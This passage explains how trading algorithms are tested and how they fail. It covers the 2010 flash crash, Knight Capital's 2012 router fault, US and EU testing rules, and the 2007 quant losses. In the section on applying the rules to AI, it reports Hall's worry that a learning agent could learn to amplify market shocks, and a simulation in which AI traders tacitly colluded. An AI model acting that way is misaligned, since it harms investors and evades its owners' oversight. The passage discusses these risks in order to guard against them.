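The program thus sold more contracts during the recovery than during the fall, while following the same rule. Much of the danger depended on how many buyers there were, which no test of the program could have measured. The exchange's objection does not rule out that the program contributed to the crash, since a modest share of sales can still matter when hardly anyone is buying.

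Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders responded to price changes in much the same way during the fall as at other times. Using records of every E-mini trade, from more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out the 16 most active accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little. They measured how these accounts' combined holdings moved each second with the price changes of that second and the twenty before it. Only the response to the price change four seconds earlier differed noticeably during the fall. The slower market makers, who also buy and resell through the day, did change how they responded to prices.

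The fast traders could not have absorbed the selling without behaving very differently. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, while investors reducing their holdings sold about 30,000 more contracts than investors adding to theirs bought. The fast traders may still have made the crash worse, as their sale of 2,000 contracts coincided with a further drop in the price. The result also describes sixteen accounts added together, so it could hide changes at individual firms that cancelled out. But if it is right, tests on 3 to 5 May would have predicted the fast traders' behaviour on 6 May quite well, and the crash would still have happened. A monitor looking for unusual behaviour among them would have detected little.

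American authorities identified another suspect in 2015, when they charged Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his home in London, with spoofing. A spoofer places orders that he means to cancel, so that others think there are more sellers or buyers than there really are. Peterson (2015) recounts in *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"* that Sarao had allegedly made $40 million this way. According to Nautilus, the CFTC alleged in its complaint that his orders on 6 May "directly contributed" to the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but the plea did not establish how much his orders had moved prices that afternoon.

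Aldrich and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash. Using data from 34 trading days, they compared the orders waiting in the E-mini market with the price movement over the next five seconds. Sarao typically placed sell orders for 2,400 contracts some way above the current price. They estimated that such orders lower the price by at most 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent), while the crash lowered it by about 500. However, this estimate is an average over mostly calm days, and an order that has almost no effect on those days might still matter in a market close to a threshold. Aldrich and colleagues conceded that nobody could now rule out the possibility that other programs were watching for such orders and left the market because of them.

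If Sarao did contribute, a tester would have needed to include a trader trying to mislead the other programs. This can be simulated; *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019) describes a simulated market, built by Wang and Wellman, in which spoofing manipulates the price. But the tester would have had to think of spoofing and guess which false signals would fool other firms' software.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, put more weight on the links between markets. Arbitrageurs normally connect a large seller in one market to buyers in the others. If they stop, the seller can reach only local buyers, and the price can fall far. They estimate that the link between the E-mini and SPY broke at about 2:44:27, a minute before the pause, and stayed broken until about 2:53:33. They call their evidence "suggestive", which is fair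 for a study of a single crash. Menkveld (2017), in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, found the same kind of break in the 31 hardest-hit shares, whose prices on different exchanges diverged seconds before they fell.

The arbitrageurs may have stopped because they reached a safety limit. Aldrich and colleagues conjectured that they had bought futures and sold shares as prices fell, until their positions reached the maximum allowed by the clearing firms that guarantee their trades. A simulation of the E-mini market alone would not have reproduced this, however accurate its traders were. It would have needed to include several exchanges, the arbitrageurs trading between them and each arbitrageur's position limits. Menkveld's finding is more encouraging for live monitoring, because an exchange could watch for such price gaps. Whether a few seconds' warning is useful depends partly on how often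 the gaps appear without a crash.

Aldrich and colleagues also found a fault that the official account had not covered. Some trades in SPY made away from the exchanges reached the public price feed up to 90 seconds late and unlabelled as late, which made the reported price flicker between old and new values. They counted 878 quarter-second intervals on 6 May in which reported prices differed by more than 50 cents, and no more than one on any other day they sampled. They could not tell whether the late reports had scared traders away or were a by-product of the rush. They were also unsure whether the five-second pause had ended the fall. In their reading of the data, prices kept falling for about another 15 seconds and turned only when the late reports also stopped for a while.

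Several of these explanations could be true at once. A large sale might start a fall that fast trading speeds up and broken links make worse. But each explanation calls for a different test, and researchers with detailed trading records were still proposing new causes nine years later. As Aldrich and colleagues pointed out, researchers did not have the rules of the programs that had been trading. They also could not rerun the afternoon. Someone designing a test in April 2010, before the crash, would have had even less information.

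Some protections work even if nobody knows the cause of a crash. A price limit would have slowed or stopped Waddell & Reed's program whether buyers had left because of Sarao's orders, delayed data or worries about Greek debt. American exchanges soon introduced trading pauses for individual shares on similar reasoning.

### Rebuilding the crash in a simulator

Aldrich and colleagues also built an agent-based simulation of the crash, with only three traders. One represents everyone except the high-frequency traders. At each turn, it either buys or sells one contract at random or adds an order to those already waiting. The other two are high-frequency traders, which change their behavior only when the price has moved two ticks (the smallest possible price steps) over the last two turns. After a two-tick fall, they sell to every buyer at the best price and then offer to trade again one tick lower.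 After a two-tick rise, they do the reverse.

A run lasts 100,000 turns, or about 17 minutes of market time. A run counts as a crash if the price moves more than 5%, up or down, within about a minute. The researchers varied how often the ordinary trader gets a turn and made 100 runs at each setting. They then repeated the experiment with the ordinary trader's orders tilted about 9% towards selling, to represent Waddell & Reed.

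| Share of turns taken by the ordinary trader | Crashes in 100 runs, balanced orders | Crashes in 100 runs, extra selling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 2 |
| 70% | 11 | 22 |
| 60% | 45 | 54 |
| 50% | 53 | 68 |
| 20% | 72 | 85 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 100 |

The results support part of the official account. A large seller and fast traders with simple rules are enough to cause a crash without bad news or a manipulator, and extra selling makes one more likely. The risk also rises steeply as ordinary traders leave. A tester who tried only the 80% setting with balanced orders would have seen 100 runs without a crash, even though nearly half the runs crash at 60%.

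But this does not show that the real crash happened in the same way. The modellers already knew what event they wanted to explain, and they gave the fast traders a rule that almost always turns a small price move into a crash once ordinary traders are scarce. They said that the rule did not accurately describe real firms and that other models could reproduce the event. In *Rock around the Clock*, Jacob Leal, Napoletano and Roventini (2014) had already produced flash crashes through a different mechanism, in which fast traders leave wide gaps between buying and selling prices and then sell at the same time. Since both models produce crashes, simulating a crash cannot show which mechanism caused the one in 2010.

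A model can also reproduce only part of an event. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) describes a simulation with a seller modelled on the real one. Buy orders almost vanish, and the price crashes and then recovers, much as in 2010. But the simulation lacks the long period of wild prices that followed the real crash, because its traders have no lasting reaction to recent events. The model might help in studying how a crash begins, but a firm could not rely on it to test how its program would cope with the hour after it.

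At the 70% setting, the three-trader model crashes in 11% of runs even without a large seller. A trading day contains about 23 such runs, so this would mean two or three crashes a day. The 80% setting produced no crashes in 100 runs, but by the rule of three its crash rate could still be as high as 3% per run, or about two crashes every three days. The real E-mini market crashes far less often than that, so the model can illustrate a mechanism but cannot be used to estimate how often crashes will happen. A harder test would be to set the model's traders to match the records of the calm days of 3, 4 and 5 May and see whether the simulated market stays calm on all three.

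## Knight Capital and the rules that make firms test trading software

In 2012, a program at the New Jersey broker Knight Capital did something that nobody at the firm wanted, unlike the programs that traded on 6 May 2010, which mostly did what their owners intended. A simple check could have prevented the failure. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares at the time. The fullest account of the failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

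### One server out of eight

Knight's order router, SMARS, received large "parent" orders and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges. An old function of the router, called Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the router's code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending child orders even after the parent order was complete, but this did no harm as long as the function stayed off.

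In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace the old Power Peg function and reused the flag that had once activated that function, a yes-or-no marker on each order. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to be checked.

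On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth server the reused flag started Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, meaning it sold shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

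While trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well. From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

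### What a check could have found

The SEC named three simple precautions that could have exposed the problem: a second check of the installation, a procedure for reading the error emails, and a retest of Power Peg in 2005. Knight needed to test the eight servers as installed. Testing the new code in a laboratory would not have been enough, because the new code worked.

If Knight had connected all eight servers to a dummy exchange and sent them test orders at random, each order would have had a one-in-eight chance of reaching the faulty server, and 23 orders would have had a 95% chance of exposing it. That test would have taken minutes, whereas ruling out a rate of one market crash a decade requires 30 years of failure-free trading.

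The dummy exchange could have filled every order it received without any other traders, and Power Peg would have kept sending more. The booksellers' programs, by contrast, each worked properly until they interacted.

Knight's failure was therefore not a run-away feedback loop. Power Peg kept trading because it no longer kept count of the shares it had traded, and would have done so whether or not anyone reacted. The failure did affect other people, since in 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Other firms' programs presumably responded to such moves, but the SEC described no chain of reactions that continued after Knight stopped sending orders.

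Knight had reviewed its safeguards the year before. Its compliance department listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to SMARS, and the positions grew to more than 3,000 times that amount. Senior staff could see them growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

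Knight had an earlier, smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks left test data in place after a weekend exercise and used it to quote prices on Monday morning. The mistake cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could send mistaken orders for different reasons.

### The American rule

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent such accidents. The SEC had adopted rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010, six months after the May crash. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block orders that fall outside set price or size limits or look like duplicates. The controls must also block any order that would take the firm or a customer over a set credit or capital limit. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year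 that they comply with the rule.

In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a certificate that, because of a drafting error, stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

The rule suits failures like Knight's, since a capital limit that worked would have stopped the router early whatever the cause of the fault. It is less suited to feedback loops, which can involve orders that contain no errors. On 6 May 2010, Waddell & Reed was selling the contracts it meant to sell, without duplicates or mistyped prices. A capital limit caps what one firm can add to a crash, but a broker bases it on how much money the firm can afford to risk, which may be far more than the market can absorb at the time. The rule also requires only that controls be "reasonably designed",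 which is much weaker than a guarantee.

### What European firms must test

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, sets more detailed testing requirements for European investment firms that trade by algorithm.

Before using a trading algorithm or a substantial update to one, a firm must test it by a method set out in advance, and someone chosen by senior management must approve its release. Conformance tests check whether the algorithm works as intended with the exchange's matching system, which pairs buyers with sellers, and whether it reads the exchange's data properly. The firm must test most other behaviour in an environment separate from its live trading systems. Knight's accident with the test data shows one reason for keeping the two apart. Before the algorithm goes live, the firm must also limit the number of instruments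 it trades, orders it sends and exchanges it uses, and the size of its positions.

Firms must run a stress test once a year to check that their systems can handle twice the highest number of messages they sent and received in the past six months, and twice their highest volume of trading over the same period. This is a sensible test of capacity, but it does not measure how the trading would affect the market. Knight's router did not lack capacity, since it sent millions of orders in 45 minutes.

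A test at twice a firm's own recent peak can also fall well short of a real emergency. On 6 May 2010, Waddell & Reed sold on average at least fifteen times as fast as in its earlier large sale, so a test at twice the pace of that sale's busiest minutes would probably still have been too mild.

RTS 6 also includes limits on the price, value and size of every order before it leaves the firm, and on the number of messages sent. Size limits alone would probably not have helped Knight, because its unwanted trades averaged only about 100 shares each. Another safeguard, the execution throttle, fits the case better because it switches the system off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on. If Knight had allowed no more than 100 trades per customer order, the 212 orders could have produced at most 21,200 trades instead of more than 4 million.

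The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, tells firms to add up the child orders and check the total against the parent order, so that the executing algorithm does not go into a loop. Power Peg lost this check in 2005. ESMA's guidance here concerns a single program repeating itself, a fault its owner can find and fix alone.

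Finally, firms must have a kill switch that can cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, and they must know which algorithm sent each order. They must also be able to switch an algorithm off. Knight would have needed to do this, because Power Peg would have sent new orders after the old ones were cancelled. A firm can easily test the kill switch by pressing it and checking whether any orders remain.

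RTS 6 also requires a firm to be able to shut its system down "without creating disorderly trading conditions", which is much harder to test. If one dealer leaves a calm market, the others can usually take over its business, but on 6 May 2010 many share dealers paused their programs at about the same time. Each could have tested its own shutdown beforehand on a quiet day and seen no disorder.

Exchanges have corresponding duties, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), or RTS 7, sets the technical standards for them. Article 48 of the underlying directive requires exchanges to make members test their algorithms, and to provide environments for the tests, so that algorithmic trading does not create or contribute to disorderly conditions. Exchanges must also be able to pause trading when prices move sharply, though this safeguard has its own problems.

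### The duty not to contribute to disorder

The most ambitious requirement in RTS 6 is that a firm's testing methods must ensure that its system "does not contribute to disorderly trading conditions". The firm has to test this, too, away from the live market. That separation protects real investors from programs that might cause crashes, but it also means the test excludes the other traders whose reactions the firm needs to know about.

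A firm could test its trading program by replaying recorded orders, but those orders do not change in response to what the program does. It could simulate rival traders, but it would have to guess how they would react. It could also use an exchange's test system at the same time as other members, but they are there to check their own software, with no real money at stake, and have little reason to run their best strategies where competitors might study them.

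Even if every member ran its real programs in the same test, the test would not fully reproduce a crash. A trader's behavior in a crash depends on what it already holds and how much it has lost that day, but in a test everyone can start with no positions or losses. The arbitrageurs who may have hit their position limits in 2010, for example, had built up those positions in several markets, and one exchange's test system would contain only its own market.

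The results would also go out of date. Under RTS 6, a firm must test again after substantial changes to its own system or its access to the exchange, and must review its algorithms once a year. It does not have to test again when a rival changes its software, and it would rarely know about the change. If twenty firms each updated one program a month, the mix of programs in the market would change about once per trading day on average.

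It is also hard to decide what counts as a contribution. In the earlier worked example, one AI agent alone made a 1% fall 0.004 of a percentage point worse. With 239 agents already in the market, the total fall is 22.7%, and adding one more takes it to 25%. That last agent makes the fall 2.3 points worse, more than 500 times its effect alone, with the same code. A firm that tested its agent alone could report in good faith that it did not contribute to disorder, even if a regulator who studied the crash afterwards found that it did.

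The duty to test is still useful because it lets a firm measure its own part of the feedback loop. The firm can feed its system a falling price, record how much the system sells and set a cap. Firms must also adjust their risk limits when changes in price and liquidity alter the effect of their orders on the market. ESMA recommends measuring that effect during the trading day, where feasible, and updating the pre-trade limits accordingly.

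This could do more against run-away loops than any of the tests. In the worked example, a doubling of price impact raised the gain of 200 agents from 0.8 to 1.6. If every firm halved its agents' selling whenever price impact doubled, the gain would stay at 0.8, and no firm would need to know another's trading rules. But firms would have to measure the change within minutes, since most of the buyers disappeared that quickly on 6 May 2010. Tighter limits would also restrict purchases, so a market of cautious firms might have fewer buyers when it needed them.

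### Applying the rules to AI

ESMA acknowledged that neither RTS 6 nor the directive behind it deals specifically with AI. Their requirements still apply to a firm whose algorithm uses AI, even if the firm bought the algorithm from a supplier. The EU's AI Act adds little for now because it does not class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk. The briefing is guidance for national regulators, and ESMA (2026) described it as non-binding.

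It grew partly out of a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, after which ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' pre-trade controls. Most firms had such controls, but the way they set and managed them varied and was "not always robust".

For AI, the most useful part of the guidance concerns gradual change. ESMA lists retraining a machine-learning component as a change after which firms should consider testing again. It also warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a large, untested change. Suppose each weekly retraining makes an agent sell 1% more in response to the same price fall. After a year, the agent would sell 68% more. If all the agents in a market drifted this way, a loop gain of 0.6 would reach 1.0. Comparing each version with the one from a year earlier would reveal the drift, but comparing it with last week's version probably would not.

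ESMA also noted that some firms use AI to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms turn into orders, often with no person involved. It told firms to consider the full range of possible signals when setting their limits. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, had earlier described this arrangement as less dangerous than letting a neural network trade directly. That seems right for a single firm, since a conventional algorithm is easier to predict and limit. But the arrangement offers less protection if several firms' models produce the same sell signal, because their algorithms will all sell.

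Hall (2024) made a detailed case for testing AI traders more thoroughly in *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech giving his own views. He was concerned about future risks, not anything he saw in markets at the time. He worried, among other things, that neural networks can change their answers abruptly. In a well-known experiment, a change too small for people to notice made an image classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon with high confidence. Hall asked whether a tiny change in prices could likewise turn a "buy" into a "strong sell". If so, testing an AI trader at one price would reveal little about how it would behave at a slightly different price.

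He also worried about a trading agent that learns to predict other traders. It might discover that it earns most when markets are unstable and so learn to make shocks worse. Nobody would notice on an ordinary day, because there would be no shock to amplify.

Hall therefore called for extensive training, sandbox trials in which many agents trade with one another, and stress scenarios designed to find bad reactions. The tests should show how an agent responds to a shock as well as whether its owner survives one. Firms should keep repeating them, because an agent that goes on learning can forget what it learned earlier or change in response to its rivals.

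This goes well beyond testing at double the highest message count of the past six months. There is evidence that such sandboxes reveal things that other tests miss. Hall cited a simulation by Winston Dou and colleagues in which AI traders, in some settings, earned almost as much as a cartel would, although nobody had programmed them to collude. A test of one trader could not have shown this. But the builder of a sandbox must still choose which agents to put in it, and a firm normally has only its own.

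Hall did not present testing as a guarantee. He thought firms could not fully remove unpredictable behaviour and poor adaptation to new conditions, so AI traders would also need internal loss limits, human oversight and a kill switch. He also held managers responsible for whatever happened: "the buck stops with the manager". A manager who chooses a complex model over a simpler one also chooses the ways in which it differs, and cannot later blame those differences for the harm.

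This gives managers a strong reason to test carefully and to prefer simple systems. It would have worked well for Knight, where one firm was at fault and bore most of the loss. Responsibility is harder to assign when 240 agents at different firms have each added a little to a crash and every manager can show that their agent passed its tests. Hall left that risk to the Financial Policy Committee, which would watch for it by monitoring markets and stress-testing the whole system.

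Human oversight may also become harder. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in 2026 that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", as Banking Exchange reported. She thought it unrealistic to have a person involved in everything an agent does.

A group of bankers, technologists and academics that advises on AI in British finance discussed kill switches in February. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members thought agents might act too fast for existing oversight, and some asked whether switching off a system could block payments elsewhere. Both concerns are plausible. Knight's staff had 45 minutes to act on a fault in their own software, and their remedy spread it to seven more servers.

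In October 2025, Hall told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By November 2026, he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). This doesn't contradict his earlier statement, which was about current use. A firm could follow RTS 6 fully and still miss the three dangers he warned of, because each depends on how its agents and other firms' agents respond to one another.

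## August 2007 and the limits of testing on past prices

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds lost heavily on the same few days. These were quantitative funds, which choose shares using statistical models fitted to past prices and company accounts. Most balanced the shares they held with an equal value of shares sold short, so that their gains and losses from a general rise or fall in the market would roughly cancel out. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) cites press reports of losses between 5% and 30% since the start of the month. The funds were losing money even as the S&P 500 rose on both 7 and 8 August.

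### A simulated fund

Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' own trades, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same family. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. Out of N shares, share i gets a position of

−(rᵢ − r) / N,

where rᵢ is its return yesterday and r is the average return. If three shares returned +3%, 0% and −3%, the strategy shorts the first, ignores the second and buys the same amount of the third. It makes money when yesterday's moves partly reverse, which they often do, because it buys from people in a hurry to sell. It loses when a large seller keeps selling for days.

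Tested on past prices, the strategy had a positive average daily return, before trading costs, in every year from 1995 to 2006. But the average fell from 1.38% to 0.15% over those years as more money went into similar funds. Many managers made up for the lower returns by borrowing. To match the 1998 average of 0.57% a day, a fund in 2006 would have had to hold about $4 of shares and sell $4 short for every $1 of capital, instead of $1 of each.

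| August 2007 | Return with $1 held and $1 short per $1 of capital | Return with $4 held and $4 short per $1 of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

Over the whole week, including a small gain on Monday, the strategy lost only 0.43% without borrowing and 1.72% with it. But by Thursday evening the version with borrowing had lost over a quarter of its capital. Many real funds had cut their positions by then, by choice or because their lenders insisted, so they missed part of Friday's rebound.

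In 2006 the strategy's daily returns had a standard deviation of 0.52%. By that measure, the three-day loss without borrowing was 7.6 standard deviations. If daily returns were independent and followed a bell curve, a loss that large would occur about once in 800 billion years. Goldman Sachs's finance chief spoke of 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. The sensible conclusion is that returns did not follow a bell curve. Khandani and Lo thought that either extreme returns are much more common than a bell curve predicts, or the standard deviation itself sometimes jumps. They added that statistics based only on records with no extreme event cannot reflect the possibility of one.

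A careful tester in July 2007 might have tried the strategy on a past crisis, and August 1998 was an obvious choice. Russia defaulted on its bonds on 17 August that year, and Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had borrowed heavily, came close to collapse. The simulated strategy would have passed this test easily. It gained 0.96% on the day of the default and 1.04% on 21 August, when Long-Term Capital Management lost $550 million. The strategy's largest one-day loss in August and September was 1.62%, and it gained 6.59% the next day.

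Khandani and Lo suggested three reasons for the difference. In 1998 fewer firms ran both bond and share strategies, less money followed the share strategies, and the funds borrowed less. A file of past share prices contains none of this information.

### Who was selling

Their explanation for 2007 is that somebody quickly sold off at least one large portfolio of this kind. The seller may have been a bank's trading desk, or a fund with several strategies, that had lost money on American mortgages and needed cash, and shares were the easiest thing to sell. The sale pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds held. The seller also bought back its short positions, which pushed up the prices of shares that those funds had sold short. The funds then cut their own positions, which moved prices further in the same directions.

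Several facts fit this account. The market as a whole did not fall on the first two days. Losses were worst among certain groups of medium-sized companies. Their shares suit such funds best because the largest companies offer too little profit and the smallest are hard to trade in volume. Prices also rebounded sharply on Friday, which would be odd if investors had learned something bad about the companies.

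But Khandani and Lo inferred all of this from returns. They had no trading records from the funds or their lenders, and called their hypotheses tentative. They could not tell whether a lender had forced the first sale or several managers had separately decided to reduce risk, without realising how many others held the same shares.

A follow-up with the same title (Khandani and Lo, 2008) examined about 805 million trades from public records, which do not identify the traders. Its simulations suggested slow selling through July, followed by two bursts, one on the morning of 1 August and a longer one from the opening until 1 p.m. on 6 August. It also found signs that short-term traders withdrew money starting on 8 August. 6 August had looked ordinary in the daily figures, with a gain of 0.50% for the simulated strategy.

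The evidence was still indirect. In 2007 the two researchers had written that some people in the industry already knew what had happened, but by 2008 they thought that even those directly involved might not have been fully aware of what was happening around them.

### What a backtest leaves out

Recorded prices cannot change in response to a strategy's orders, so a backtest has to assume what price each order would have got. The simplest backtests fill every order at the last traded price, or halfway between the best bid and the best offer. Better ones estimate each order's price impact from its size, as *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* explains. This corrects for the effect of the fund's own trades, but not for that of trades by other funds following the same signal.

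Suppose fifty funds each hold 100,000 shares of one company at $100, and selling 100,000 shares pushes the price down by 0.1%. If one fund sells, the price ends at $99.90 and the fund gets an average of about $99.95 a share, so the sale costs it $5,000 on a $10 million position. A good backtest would include that cost, and a live sale would confirm it.

Now the signal changes and all fifty funds sell at once. The price falls 5% to $95, and the average fund gets $97.50 a share. The program and the order are the same, but the sale costs the fund $250,000, fifty times as much.

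Fewer sellers can start the same fall if the funds have borrowed money. Suppose each fund has put in $2.5 million of its own money, borrowed the other $7.5 million, and sells everything if it loses 10% of its own money. Twenty-five funds sell because their owners need cash for something else. The price falls by 2.5%, which costs each of the other funds $250,000, or 10% of its own money. They sell too, and the price falls by another 2.5 points, which a backtest of the 10% limit would miss.

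A tester who suspected crowding could multiply the price impact by fifty and rerun the backtest. That would take minutes and give roughly the right answer, but the tester would need to know that there were fifty funds. Khandani and Lo listed several likely reasons for the size of the losses, including a general lack of awareness of how crowded these strategies had become.

Backtesting can itself lead funds to crowd into the same trades. Researchers at different firms search the same historical data and find the same patterns, and many of them use the same commercial software to measure risk. A strategy that does well on that data attracts more money. Khandani and Lo imagined funds that buy every share with an odd identification number and short every share with an even one. If enough money were invested by this arbitrary rule and one large fund closed its positions, the other funds would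 lose money, regardless of the rule's past returns.

Recent figures suggest that crowding is still a problem. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) reports Goldman Sachs data on three groups of hedge funds, which pick shares by judgement, follow systematic models or combine several strategies. From the Covid pandemic to the end of 2025, the three groups never all fell by more than 0.8% on the same day. By the rule of three, nearly six years without such a day implied, with 95% confidence, that they happen no more than about once every two years. But there were three in 2026, on 4 February, 28 July and 15 October.

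These falls were modest and far short of a run-away loop. Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* attributes the autumn's losses to geopolitical shocks and volatile credit markets as well as crowding. Still, a test using only prices from 2020 to 2025 would not have included such a day. Even a test on older crises may mislead if the model is a language model, because it may recognise them from its training.

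### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Firms often respond to changing markets by retraining their models on newer data. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues gave a general account of what happens when a model's own use has changed that data. They called the subject performative prediction. Write θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that arise once people act on its predictions. A model θ* is performatively stable if

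θ* has the lowest average loss on D(θ*).

In other words, retraining a stable model on the data that it helped to produce gives the same model back.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the settings, β is how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of the loss, and γ is how steeply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which acts like the loop gain. If the condition fails, retraining may never settle.

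Suppose that a share would rise by 1% if nobody acted on forecasts, and that people who trade on a forecast add half of the forecast rise. A first forecast of 1% leads to a rise of 1.5%. The retrained model forecasts 1.5%, which leads to a rise of 1.75%, and with further retraining the forecasts approach 2%. A forecast of 2% is exactly right, but half of the rise comes from people acting on it. The firm could mistake this accuracy for a sign that its model has no effect on the market.

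Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) pointed out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal in use. Suppose that trading on the forecast also makes the rise less certain, with a standard deviation half the size of the forecast. A forecast of 2% is then right on average but has a mean squared error of 1. A forecast of 1% is half a point too low on average, but its mean squared error is only 0.5 because it causes less trading. Retraining still settles on 2%, because each round fits the data that the last model produced and ignores how a different model would change the data.

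### When the better model becomes the worse one

In *Algometrics*, Schmitt (2026) applied similar ideas to forecasts of prices and other time series. Schmitt distinguished a model's historical risk, which is its average error when nobody acts on its forecasts, from its deployment risk, which is its average error when people do.

The first result is that past data may contain no information about the difference. In the simplest version, the next price move is

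m + bA + noise,

where m is the part that can be predicted from history, A is the trading that the model causes and b is the effect of that trading. Before anyone uses the model, A is always zero. A market where b is 0 and one where b is −2 therefore leave identical records, though the same model can do well in one and badly in the other. Collecting more records of this kind does not help.

The second result concerns choosing between models. A signal H, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, predicts the next price move, which on past data is H plus noise of variance σ². A model forecasts cH, where c is between 0 and 1. Once people trade on the forecast, their trading uses up part of the move, which becomes H − kαcH plus noise. Here α measures how widely traders have adopted the model and k how strongly their trading affects the price. Subtracting the actual move from the forecast and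 squaring gives a mean squared error of

(c(1 + kα) − 1)² + σ².

On past data α is 0, so a bold model with c = 1 is the best possible. In use, its error rises to (kα)² + σ². A cautious model with a smaller c becomes more accurate than the bold one when

kα > (1 − c)/(1 + c).

In Schmitt's example the cautious model has c = 0.25, k is 1.35 and σ is 0.5. The ranking reverses when kα passes 0.6, or when α passes about 0.44:

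| Adoption α | Error of the bold model (c = 1) | Error of the cautious model (c = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (past data) | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.07 | 0.42 |

A firm that relied on past data would choose the bold model. At full adoption, that model's error would be about five times the cautious model's.

Schmitt cited August 2007 as the standard real example of similar strategies failing together, but the comparison with the formula is loose. In the formula, trading on a forecast shrinks the predicted move. The formula also covers only one step, so it leaves out any further reactions. It shows that a backtest can select the wrong model, which is a different failure from a crash.

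Each time all the users of the bold model retrain it on the latest data, the new c is 1 − (kα × the old c). When kα is 0.6, c moves from 1 to 0.4, 0.76 and 0.54, and settles at 0.625, where the forecasts are as accurate as they can be. When kα is 1.35, c moves from 1 to −0.35, 1.47 and −0.99, and the swings keep growing. The users would trade with the signal in one period and against it in the next, and their trades would grow over time. This would happen even though each retraining fitted the latest data correctly.

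Schmitt also gave a condition under which past data are good enough. The gap between the two kinds of risk is at most the average size of the trades multiplied by the market's sensitivity to them and by how fast the loss grows with the error. Whether a model needs more than a backtest may therefore depend more on how much money it moves than on how complicated it is. For a shared model, the trades of everyone who uses it count.

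### Randomised live trades

A firm can learn about feedback by deliberately varying its actions. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, by Wager, Chamandy and colleagues at Stanford and Google, tried this with a predictive system in a search engine. The method adds a small random amount to each prediction before the system uses it, then checks whether the system's next predictions depend on the amounts added. Only feedback could cause such a dependence, since the amounts are random. If the feedback is linear, its strength is the slope of the next predictions against the amounts added. A trading firm could do much the same by randomising the size or timing of its orders.

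Schmitt's third result limits the error of such an experiment. A firm makes n randomised trades and fits a linear model with p coefficients, one of which is b. With probability at least 1 − δ, its estimate of the average price move after any trade within the model's range is off by at most

e = (σL²/λ) × √(2p ln(2p/δ) / n),

and its estimate of deployment risk is off by at most 2Be + e². Here σ is the size of the noise, L is a cap on the combined size of the model's inputs and trades, and B is a cap on the gap between the forecast and the true average move. The last term, λ, measures how much the inputs and trades varied independently of one another. Four times as many trades halve e. But halving the size of the test trades can cut λ to a quarter, and the firm then needs sixteen times as many trades to get the same bound.

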